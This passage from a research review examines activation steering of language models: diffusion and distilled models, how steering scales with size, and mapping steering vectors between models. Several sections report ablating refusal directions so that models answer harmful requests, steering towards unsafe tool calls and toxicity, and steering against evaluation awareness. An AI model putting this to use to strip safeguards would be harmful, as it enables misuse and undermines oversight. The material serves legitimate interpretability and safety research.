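Difference-of-means steering worked well in SEDD and DREAM, had little effect in LLaDA, and seriously damaged MDLM's text. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data but different training objectives, so the difference between their results must come from the objective or from chance differences between training runs. MDLM's features were also more similar to DREAM's than to SEDD's. DREAM is more than 50 times as large as MDLM but has a related training objective.

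Timed SAE steering was more consistent, but not always better. In DREAM, difference-of-means steering had almost the same effect and produced more fluent text. Low perplexity can be misleading in LLaDA, because strong steering made its text repetitive and therefore easy to predict. A separate fluency score, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.56 to 2.97 with timed SAE steering.

The best time to steer depends on the model and the property. In MDLM, half of the change in topic features occurred in the first 2% of denoising, but sentiment features didn't reach the halfway point until 23%. In DREAM, all three properties formed in the final quarter, so a schedule that suits MDLM would stop steering before they began to form. DREAM's developers started from a model that generates text from left to right, which may explain the delay.

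Two other studies support the view that editing activations can work in this architecture. *ILRR* (2026) reports successful steering of sentiment and toxicity in LLaDA and MDLM. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) examines refusal and reports that the early denoising steps and the middle-to-late layers had the most influence. It also reports that a direction from a diffusion model did not work reliably in a left-to-right transformer.

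### Reasoning-distilled models

A reasoning-distilled model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model and typically writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Such a model can have the same architecture as an ordinary chat model, so comparing the two helps separate the effects of training from those of architecture. Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B in their 2026 conference paper, *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*.

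The researchers used questions that tempt people into errors such as the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They used a linear probe to find a direction related to these errors in each model's activations before the model began to answer. They then added this direction continuously at a fixed strength and measured how often the model gave the tempting wrong answer.

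In Llama, the error rate varied steadily with steering strength, between 31% and 69% across the range (a difference of 37.5 percentage points before rounding). None of the answers was incoherent. In the distilled model, Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. The error rate fluctuated slightly, with a range of 5 points at layer 31, and showed no stable relation to steering strength. A probe could still detect the distinction in the distilled model's activations.

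One possible explanation is that the chain of thought gives the model many chances to move away from the initial push. The direction that separates the two kinds of answer also changed during the reasoning, so a vector computed at the start may not have suited later steps. But the steering strength may have been wrong for the distilled model. Liu and Sreedhar do not rule out that steering would work with a calibrated vector that changes during the reasoning, or with one applied at more layers.

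### Architecture, training or tuning?

Architecture affects where and when researchers need to intervene, but there is little evidence that it determines whether a model can be steered. The fairest comparison is between Mamba and BTLM, because they shared pretraining data and chat training. Both responded weakly to steering and the difference between them was small, but this is only one pair of models.

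The evidence that training affects steering is stronger. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture but responded very differently. A badly chosen steering strength is unlikely to explain the difference, because 20 strengths were tried separately on each model. Llama and its distilled relative differed even more, but that comparison is less conclusive because the steering strength was not calibrated.

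Tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. It raised the share of successful function vectors from 20% to 52% at the 90% level, and changing the form of the edit reversed the ranking of Pythia and the Mamba models. The best evidence that a model resists steering is therefore failure after a thorough search, and function vectors failed this way in many cases, even among ordinary transformers. To separate the effect of architecture from those of training and tuning, researchers would need to train several architectures on the same data with the same objective, give each the same tuning budget, and test the chosen settings on new prompts.

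## Are larger models harder to steer?

Several studies found that larger models are harder to steer, but others found no difference or the opposite. The studies differ in how strongly they steered, what they steered towards and how they measured success, which explains some of the disagreement.

### Refusal in Llama 2

The best-known evidence of a decline comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions where one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. They added a difference-of-means vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of refusing changed. To the largest effect in each model, they fitted the curve

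y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model.

The fit is not evidence that the decline is exponential, because a curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through almost any three values that fall quickly and then slowly. Outside the range of the data, the curve also gives impossible results. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it gives a change in probability of 1.66, but the maximum possible change is 1. More than 90% of the decline is between 7B and 13B, so if the 7B model happened to be unusually easy to steer, hardly any trend would remain.

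Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after it is added. But they did not try stronger steering, which they list as a next step, and the larger models may simply have needed it. They also tested only refusal. At all three sizes, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it, perhaps because safety training had already moved the models most of the way towards refusing.

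### Unwanted behaviours in OLMo 2

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, found a similar pattern in written answers. To produce examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers, they steered OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. They compared the 7B and 32B versions on 16 combinations of these four behaviours and four ways of computing the vector.

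The score combined whether the answer showed the behaviour, whether it was coherent, and how varied its vocabulary was. The 7B model scored significantly higher in eight combinations and the 32B model in two, with no clear difference in the other six. The 7B model was also better on average at showing the behaviour, so the result does not depend only on coherence and variety.

Both models received the same ten steering strengths, applied at every layer. The 32B model has more layers, so the same strength changed it in more places. It might have done better at strengths chosen separately for it. Deshpande and colleagues also caution that two models from one family cannot establish a general rule.

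### False facts in Gemma 3

Trying a range of strengths avoids this problem, but larger models still did worse in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026), a forum post. Its author used Anthropic's Claude to test Google's Gemma 3 models on the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about caracaras. A caracara is a falcon, so steering counted as successful if the answer contained the word "owl". The author also used five simple Python problems to measure the damage to the model's other abilities.

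The experiment tested for a window of strengths at which the model gave the wrong answer but could still write code. For example, if a small model starts to say "owl" at a strength of 8 and stops writing working code at 12, its window is 8 to 12. A larger model that also breaks down at 12 but would need 15 to say "owl" has no window. In the experiment, the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, about Australia's capital and the planets, gave the same pattern in the three smallest models, with narrower windows in the larger ones.

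The author was concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers can try to steer a model towards believing that a test is a real situation, which is also a false belief. If the window keeps narrowing as models improve, this use of steering may stop working.

Commenters objected that the experiment used a very simple method, and one recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. Another suggested that Google had done something to its open models that made them resist steering. The author thought this unlikely, because Gemma is meant for research, and accepted that specific false facts may be especially hard to steer towards. The author was more worried about the difference between small and large models. Better methods might restore the effect, but a safety plan that relied on steering would need a new method whenever the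 old one stopped working.

The larger models may also have been harder to steer because they were more confident in the right answers. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. If it assigns the right answer a probability of 60%, steering has to change the logit difference by about 0.4 to make the two equally likely. If it assigns 99.9%, the change has to be about 6.9, or 17 times as large. The experiment did not separate the effect of confidence from that of size. A further experiment could do so by using questions on which the small and large models are equally confident.

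### What tuning recovered in AntiPaSTO

One commenter, who was developing a different steering method called AntiPaSTO, reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The published results (Clark 2026, *AntiPaSTO*) are more mixed. The method learns small changes to a model's weights instead of adding a vector to its activations. It trains on 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model to be honest or dishonest. Clark then tested whether steering changed the models' decisions in 1,360 moral dilemmas.

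The score in the table runs from 0 to 100. It rises when answers about honesty change as intended, and falls when they change the wrong way or when answers to unrelated questions change. The prompting baseline was an instruction to the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest.

| Model | Settings | AntiPaSTO | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Default | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Default | 31.2 | 4.5 |
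| Gemma 3 4B | Default | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Best of several | 43.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Default | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Default | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | Best of several | 25.7 | 0.0 or 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best of several | 9.4 | 19.9 |

(The paper gives two different prompting scores for Qwen3 14B.)

With default settings, the score fell as the models grew, and training often failed above 4 billion parameters. Other settings recovered high scores in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, so size is not the only obstacle. Clark attributes the decline mainly to a lack of tuning. This is plausible, because developing the method involved more than 2,400 runs on small models and only a limited search on large ones.

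However, the scores for the larger models are the best of several runs. Most random starting points failed, so a user might have to train the method many times to get one good result. The best run on Gemma 3 12B also had large side effects. It changed 68% of the answers to control questions, such as maths problems and favourite colours, compared with 20% in the 270M model.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether ordinary vector addition works less well in larger models. The method scored close to zero in nearly every model, so its scores had little room to fall as size increased.

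### Endogenous steering resistance

A large model can also return to its original task while steering continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this endogenous steering resistance. For example, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The second attempt still contained an odd reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

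McKenzie and colleagues used 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and SAE features unrelated to them. For each feature, they looked for the steering strength at which the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt.

With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of these cases, so the model successfully recovered in 3.8% of its answers. The recovery rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. Without steering, no model restarted any of 7,892 answers.

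The comparison between sizes has several weaknesses. The 70B model was the only very large one, and its training differed from that of the others. McKenzie and colleagues steered it 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48–62% in the other models, after finding that this layer gave clearer examples of recovery. Steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model can correct the change. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a smaller model that quietly returned to the subject. They tried to measure quiet recoveries with an automatic grader, but dropped it because it gave much higher scores than a human rater.

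McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in recovery by comparing the model's activations on questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions. They identified 26 features that distinguished the two. Removing all 26 during steering lowered the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing randomly chosen features that were about equally active did not lower either figure.

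The revised paper adds a test on 20 new questions, because the original 38 had also been used to find the features. Successful recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8% of answers when all 26 features were removed. This is a 24% reduction, but the paper's text gives 30–45%, which fits only the results for removing some of the features. With about 240 answers per condition, recoveries fell from roughly 12 to 9, which could easily be chance. The larger test on the original questions is still the main evidence for the features.

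Other controls test whether the model restarts its answer because it detects the steering itself or only because its text is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues had the model continue the beginnings of steered answers with steering turned off. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these new attempts were better. With steering on for the same questions, it restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of these attempts were better. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even if the model detects no change to its activations.

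It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after it recovers, since the steering continues. The model may simply be continuing the relevant text it has just written. To test this, the study compared 447 recovered answers with steered continuations of other relevant text. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no relevant text to continue, 30.4 with relevant text of the same length, and 54.5 for the model's own recovered answers. Having ordinary relevant text to continue thus accounts for about half of the improvement. Selection may account for some of the rest, since the recovered answers were included only if the model had recovered, while the continuations were new attempts.

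Recovery also occurred when McKenzie and colleagues steered with vectors based on Wikipedia articles instead of vectors from an SAE, but in only about 10 of 278 answers (3.6%). Telling models to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised the share of answers with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 31.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, and had smaller effects in smaller models.

Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart its answers more often, but the new attempts were no more likely to be improvements. The difference between the 8B and 70B models could therefore come partly from their training data. Even in the 70B model, fewer than 4% of steered answers recovered by restarting, which is too few to explain a large loss of steering effectiveness.

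### Evidence that size does not make steering harder

The Pythia models are well suited to studying size because their developers trained every size on the same data. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five of them on 23 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. Billa steered the models with difference-of-means vectors and measured the change in the probability of the target word. For example, a vector for Asia might make the word "Asia" more likely after a question about a country in Europe.

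| Parameters | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts classed as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average change in probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The average effect grew about 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but this growth depends on the very weak result for the smallest model. The effect had already reached 0.038 at 410M and was lower at 1B, so there is no clear trend from 410M upwards.

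The number of steerable concepts rises more smoothly and then levels off at 2.8B. However, Billa classed a concept as steerable if the model's intermediate activations already pointed to the right word often enough, which predicts whether steering will work but does not test it. The count may rise because larger models know more of the answers. The results are good evidence that steering did not get harder within this range, but weaker evidence that it got easier.

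When Wu and colleagues ran AxBench on Gemma 2, difference-of-means steering scored 0.24 in both the 2B and the 9B model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes two other studies, one in which effectiveness did not rise or fall steadily with model size and one in which larger models were not necessarily easier to steer.

An older result concerns a much more powerful intervention. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, studied models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Instead of adding a vector for a concept, Fort searched for changes to the activations of the first few tokens that would make the model write an exact text chosen beforehand. The longest text that an attacker could control was proportional to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker changed:

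t = κa

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations are changed, t is the number of output tokens controlled, and κ is a constant for each model. κ grew roughly in proportion to activation width, with one controlled output token for every 16 to 25 dimensions. At 20 dimensions per output token, changing one token's activations would control about 26 output tokens in a model with 512 dimensions and 128 in a model with 2,560.

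Larger models were therefore no harder to control when an attacker could adjust every dimension freely. But such an attack is tailored to one exact text, while a steering vector has to push many different answers towards the same concept. Fort's result is an early sign that large models are not immune to changes in their activations, but it does not predict how well ordinary steering will work.

### Why the results disagree

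The table compares the main studies of added vectors. The last column shows how the result changed in the larger models.

| Models | Strength and layers | Target | Measure | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | One strength, best layer | Refusal | Choice of answer | Weaker effect |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 32B | Same ten strengths, all layers | Four unwanted behaviours | Written answers | Usually worse |
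| Gemma 3, several sizes | Range of strengths | False facts | Written answers and coding | Narrower window |
| Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 2B to 70B | Strength set for each feature, one layer | Unrelated topics | Explicit recovery | More recovery at 70B |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Strength set for each concept, average of two layers | 500 concepts | Written answers | No change |
| Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Unscaled vector, best layer | 23 pairs of concepts | Probability of next word | Stronger at first, then level |

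Steering strength could explain why the effect fell in Llama 2 but not in Gemma 2. Ali and colleagues used one strength, while Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept in each model. If larger models need stronger steering but respond to it just as well, both results are correct. Strength does not explain the Gemma 3 results in the same way, because stronger steering made the larger Gemma 3 models incoherent.

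The difference between the Gemma 3 and Pythia results may come from how the studies measured the effect of steering. Both steered models towards wrong answers, but the Pythia study counted any rise in the probability of the wrong word, while the Gemma 3 study counted only wrong answers that the model wrote. Larger models could therefore show a slightly greater shift in probability and still be harder to steer into writing a wrong answer.

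The Pythia and Llama 2 studies also barely conflict, because the largest Pythia model that Billa tested has 6.9 billion parameters and the smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion. Steering might improve with size at first, as models learn more concepts, and then weaken as they gain layers that can counteract it. But AntiPaSTO's default scores and the Gemma 3 windows already declined among small models, so this explanation does not fit all the results.

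The choice of layer is unlikely to be the main reason steering is weaker in larger models. Ali and colleagues steered at the best single layer, Deshpande and colleagues steered at every layer, and both found weaker effects in larger models. In the study of steering resistance, however, the layer differed between models, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

The type of concept probably matters more. Most of the concepts in AxBench are harmless, whereas refusal, toxicity and sycophancy are behaviours that developers deliberately train models to show or avoid. If larger models learn more thoroughly from this training, they will be harder to steer on these behaviours but not in general. Clark's results for OLMo 3 show that training can matter at a fixed size. Among the models with 7 billion parameters, the final version trained to reason scored 6.4 and the final version trained to follow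 instructions scored 0.3. Both scores are low, and AntiPaSTO is not ordinary steering, so these results support the explanation only weakly.

A fairer test would steer models of several sizes from one family at matched depths and strengths, using both harmless concepts and trained behaviours. It would also need to measure side effects separately, because steering weakened safeguards more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

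### Models above 100 billion parameters

The largest models compared in the table have 70 billion parameters, which is small for a leading model in 2026. *Routes of Reasoning* intervened in GPT-OSS-120B, but it did so by switching experts on and off, and a mixture-of-experts model is not directly comparable with a dense model of the same size.

Billa cites research in which Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model, and changed the model's behaviour by steering along them. Anthropic has not published the model's size, and an experiment on one model cannot show whether a smaller one would have responded more strongly.

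Such tests are also hard to run. Researchers need access to the activations, which companies rarely give for their best models. Very large open models have to be split across several processors, and according to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), the common open-source steering libraries do not yet support this at large scale.

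## Can a steering vector taken from one model be used in another?

A steering vector from one model can work in another, but usually only after researchers have learned a map between the two models' activations. Most of the evidence comes from transfers between smaller and larger models of the same family, though some recent tests cross families and architectures.

### Why copying fails

The first obstacle to using a steering vector in another model is that the two models' activations can differ in width. Gemma-2-2B computes 2,304 numbers per token at each layer and Gemma-2-9B computes 3,584, so a vector from one cannot be added to an activation in the other. Even when the widths match, separately trained models use different coordinates, so the 17th number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the 17th in another's.

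Shnaidman and colleagues tried copying a vector between two models of the same width. In the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, removing the refusal direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 0%. Removing the same direction in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary transformer, had no measurable effect. They concluded that the two architectures represent refusal differently. But Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) point out in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that the experiment used no map between the two models' activation spaces. An arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. For the same reason, copying a vector between two unrelated transformers would probably have failed too.

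### Learning a map

The usual method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record each model's activations at a chosen layer.
2. Find the matrix A and the offset p for which Ah + p best predicts the second model's activation from the first model's activation h.
3. Multiply the first model's steering vector v by A.
4. Add Av to the second model's activations, at a strength chosen for that model.

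In the example of polite and rude replies, the mean activations were (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the politeness vector was (3, 1). Suppose the second model's space is the first's rotated by 90 degrees and shifted by (10, 0), so that (x, y) becomes (10 − y, x). The polite mean is then (8, 4) and the rude mean is (9, 1), so the second model's politeness vector is (−1, 3). The copied vector, (3, 1), is perpendicular to this, so adding it does not move activations along the second model's politeness direction.

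The map can be learned without polite or rude texts. Suppose three ordinary texts give (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and (10, 0), (10, 1) and (9, 0) in the second. The offset is (10, 0), because the first text is at (0, 0) in the first model. Subtracting the offset from the other two results shows that a unit of the first coordinate becomes (0, 1) and a unit of the second becomes (−1, 0). The steering vector (3, 1) therefore maps to 3 × (0, 1) + 1 × (−1, 0) = (−1, 3), as it should. The offset isn't added to the steering vector, because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another.

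Researchers also have to decide which layers of the two models to pair. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) relates many layers of one model to many layers of the other. Its method keeps the steering vector in the model it came from. It maps the other model's activation into that model, applies the vector there and maps the resulting change back.

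### From a small model to a larger relative

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map connects any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They fitted one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens, using layer 20 in both models. To remove refusals, they computed a vector in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. In the larger model, the vector mapped from the smaller model had about the same effect as the larger model's own, measured on 15 answers at each steering strength.

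A second test used 13 multiple-choice tasks on subjects such as narcissism and whether humans are watching. Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model with either its own vector or the mapped one, then correlated the two sets of logit differences across questions. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 depending on the task.

A high correlation is weak evidence that a mapped vector works, because a vector with no effect could also produce one. Suppose three questions have logit differences of −4, 0 and 4 without steering, and the model's own vector raises each by 1, to −3, 1 and 5. A mapped vector with no effect would leave them at −4, 0 and 4, which correlates perfectly with those steered values. Bello and colleagues also report small squared errors, which are some evidence that the mapped vector has an effect, but they give no figures for a random vector to compare them with.

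They also added the offset p to the mapped vector. In the two-dimensional example, this would give (9, 3), which is useless because it is perpendicular to the politeness vector. The refusal vector still worked, so the offset was presumably less harmful in the real models.

Bello and colleagues also trained a map from the smaller model's SAE coefficients, the feature strengths that an SAE computes from an activation, instead of from the raw activations. The resulting vectors steered the larger model more effectively, but the comparison covered only three behaviours: writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. They expected this result because the map no longer has to recover the features from the activation, a step that may lose information. A less interesting explanation could be that this method is close to computing a new vector in the larger model, using the SAE to label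 the texts. The map has a separate column for each feature, and training fits that column to the larger model's activations when the feature is active.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, transferred steering vectors between models with a linear map, which they fitted without running either model on text. A language model's output layer, or unembedding matrix, stores one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final activation. Models in a family share a tokenizer, so their output layers have vectors for the same tokens. Lee and colleagues fitted the map to 100,000 pairs of these vectors and applied it to steering vectors from earlier layers. In most cases, the mapped vectors had effects similar to those of the target model's own steering vectors. The tests covered toxicity in GPT-2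 and seven behaviours in Llama 3, including sycophancy and refusal.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a map between output layers works for a vector from layer 14 because the residual stream carries the added vector forward to the output, where it raises the scores of the tokens it points towards. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, a vector for preferring immediate rewards points towards "simple" and "straightforward". Some of the transfer may therefore consist of promoting the same words in both models.

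Linear maps have not always worked. According to Bello and colleagues, the concurrent study *Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models* (Oozeer et al., 2025) mainly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with affine ones. It also fitted its maps on the same data it used to compute the steering vectors. This makes success less informative, because an affine map that accurately predicts the second model's activations on those texts must also map the first model's difference of means close to the second model's own.

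### Unsafe tool calls

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used separate data to compute the steering vector and to fit the map between models. They studied models that can call tools, for example to filter job applicants. In each smaller model, they computed the vector from the activations just before the reply, weighted by how often the model went on to propose a harmful call. They fitted the map on 1,024 harmless requests only, then used the mapped vector to steer the larger model both towards and away from harmful calls.

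The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of responses with an unsafe call. Each figure comes from about 800 responses to 40 scenarios. The shuffled directions come from the same procedure, but with random reassignment of the labels that mark which requests led to unsafe calls.

| Larger model (source) | Aim | Mapped direction | Larger model's own direction | Shuffled labels |
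|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (9B) | More unsafe calls | +76.0 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B (8B) | More | +3.6 | +7.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (8B) | More | +27.5 | +76.8 | +46.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B (8B) | Fewer | −7.7 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (8B) | Fewer | −35.2 | −29.9 | −17.6 |

The mapped directions clearly had an effect, since three random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in any of the larger models, but it is much less clear what that effect was. In Llama-3.1-70B, a direction built from shuffled labels increased unsafe calls more than the mapped direction did at the same strength. In the three smaller models, the direction for unsafe calls was almost identical to a direction for calling any tool at all, with cosines above 0.99. Both directions came from responses to harmful requests, so they might differ more on ordinary tasks.

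Bonás and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each direction, which complicates the comparison between mapped directions and the larger models' own. In Ministral, the mapped direction reduced unsafe calls more than the model's own direction did, but it was applied at four times the strength. At equal strength, the model's own direction reduced them by 10.5 points and the mapped one by 7.7. Qwen3.5-27B almost never makes unsafe calls, so the study selected no strength for reducing them. There may also have been too few examples to compute a good direction from the model itself.

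More accurate maps did not produce stronger steering. The Ministral map had the lowest prediction error but the smallest effect. The Qwen map had the largest effect, even though the 256 activation components it used contained only 24% of the steering direction's squared length. The steering strengths differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but it agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that even directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to a steering vector can have much of its effect.

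The measured size of the effect also depends on which model grades it. Claude and Grok gave different labels to 59% of the 952 possible violations in Llama-3.1-70B. The reduction was 38.6 points using Claude's labels and 12.4 using Grok's, and no human checked either set.

### Across families and architectures

Bello et al., Lee et al. and Bonás et al. transferred vectors only between models of the same family. Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so their tokens don't line up. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend et al. (2025) avoided this problem by comparing whole sentences, representing each sentence by the largest value of each coordinate across its tokens. They used 500,000 sentences of ordinary text to map SAE features from Gemma 2 2B into GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

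The score below is how much steering increased a concept's frequency, as a share of the largest possible increase. If the concept appears in 20% of texts without steering and 60% with it, the increase is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so the score is 50%. The rotation method, called orthogonal Procrustes, fits the best map that only rotates or reflects the space.

| Steered model | Random direction | Linear regression | Rotation |
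|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.6% | 2.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 3.1% | 5.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five layers | 1.6% | 7.2% | 85.1% |

Puri and colleagues would have found almost no transfer if they had used only regression. More data would not have helped, because in a related test of whether the map could find the right neuron for a concept, regression did well with 10,000 sentences but scored close to chance with 500,000. The steering scores are the best results from ten strengths and do not measure fluency, but the random directions were scored the same way.

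Bosco and Srinivasan used a rotation to map a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Removing the mapped direction from Falcon-Mamba's activations raised the rate at which it answered harmful requests from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave a rate of 41.5%, and removing a random direction gave 9.0%. Refusal directions can therefore transfer between architectures as different as these, which is another reason not to read much into the LLaDA test, which used no mapping.

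The method worked less cleanly in other models. In the recurrent model RWKV-6, it raised the rate from 3.0% to 54.7%, but a random direction also raised it, to 32.3%. In the hybrid model Zamba2, intervening on the output of the Mamba blocks raised the rate from 8.9% to 93.3%, but intervening on the output of the attention blocks raised it only to 16.7%.

For most purposes, computing a new vector in the target model is easier than mapping one from another model. Bello and colleagues needed 256 prompts to compute a refusal vector directly in the larger model and 10 million tokens to train the map. Mapping may be worthwhile when labelled examples are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a mapped direction with one fitted in the target model, using the same small number of labelled prompts from the target for both. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the mapped direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts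 of an unfamiliar kind, and the fitted one detected 62.8%. This was a test of detection, and steering may not benefit as much. Mapping also needs white-box access to both models, so an attacker could not use it to steer a closed commercial model.

### Do successful maps show that models share representations?

Bosco and Srinivasan warn that a flexible map can construct the target model's refusal direction even if the two models' representations are not alike, so these results may not mean that the models represent concepts in the same way. They used a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, and argue that it therefore cannot construct a direction. They also fitted a rotation to mismatched pairs, in which the two models had read different prompts. A harm detector transferred with this rotation scored 0.33, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 1.00 for the correct pairing.

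These controls are useful but don't settle the question. A rotation can turn any single direction into any other, and in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million adjustable angles. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their rotation on harmful and harmless prompts, so the difference between the two groups was probably one of the main things it aligned. Mismatching the pairs removes information that any map would need, whether or not the representations are alike.

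They also tested the detector on a kind of harm left out of the fitting. It scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the target model's own detector. They take this as evidence of a shared representation, but the scores would also match if the map had only found the target's own direction.

Puri and colleagues fitted the map on ordinary text, which makes this explanation less likely, but there is another. Ordinary text mentions dogs, law and most other things that researchers steer towards. When a text is about dogs, both models' dog features become active, so the regression learns to map one to the other. This requires both models to represent dogs as a direction, but that direction can relate to other concepts in completely different ways in the two models.

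For example, suppose the directions for dogs and law are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model and (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in another. A linear map can send the first pair exactly to the second, even though the cosine between the two concepts is 0 in the first model, meaning no interference, and 0.6 in the second. Vector transfer through a flexible map is therefore poor evidence that the models share the interference that could make attacks transfer. A single rotation that worked for many concepts would be better evidence, because rotations preserve the cosines between them. Puri and colleagues' rotation comes closest to this, with ten concepts, but they measured steering and did not compare the cosines.

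To compare features directly, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map between the lists of 16,384 SAE directions for the two Gemma models. They report an error of about 114, far lower than for random matrices. However, separately trained SAEs list their features in unrelated orders, so features at the same position in the two lists need not correspond. If the directions have length 1, as is usual for SAEs, fitting 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113, so the reported error is about what one would expect from chance. The random matrices may have given larger errors because their rows were longer.

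*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) shows that linear maps can at least recognise texts across architectures. It fitted maps between five models, including Mamba, and used them to pick out the matching text from 32 held-out ones. The maps were right 70–97% of the time, against about 3% by chance, and the most accurate was between Mamba and a transformer. This accuracy is impressive because the study used only 128 texts to fit up to 4.2 million numbers, but telling 32 texts apart may require little more than their topics.

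In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broadest claim in this area, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as models grow and learn from more data, they converge on the same representation of the world, even across architectures and between text and images. Successful transfer is consistent with this hypothesis, but also with the simpler explanation that models trained on much the same web text learn similar things at any size. Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models that share training data and a tokenizer.

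Some results count against a strong form of convergence. Lee and colleagues found similar token geometry within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but much less within Gemma 2. Gupta and colleagues' safeguard-breaking vectors usually failed in other models, even ones of the same width. In PRISM, the map into the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, was the least accurate, with more than twice the relative error of the map into Ministral-3-14B. The Llama map ended at the model's second-to-last layer, so the choice of layer may explain the difference.

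## Which concepts can be steered, and what predicts success?

Broad tendencies such as a formal tone are generally easier to steer than specific identities or styles that affect only parts of a text. But the same concept can be easy to steer in one test and hard to steer in another. Researchers have found ways to predict which concepts can be steered, mostly for multiple-choice questions and single-word answers.

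### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

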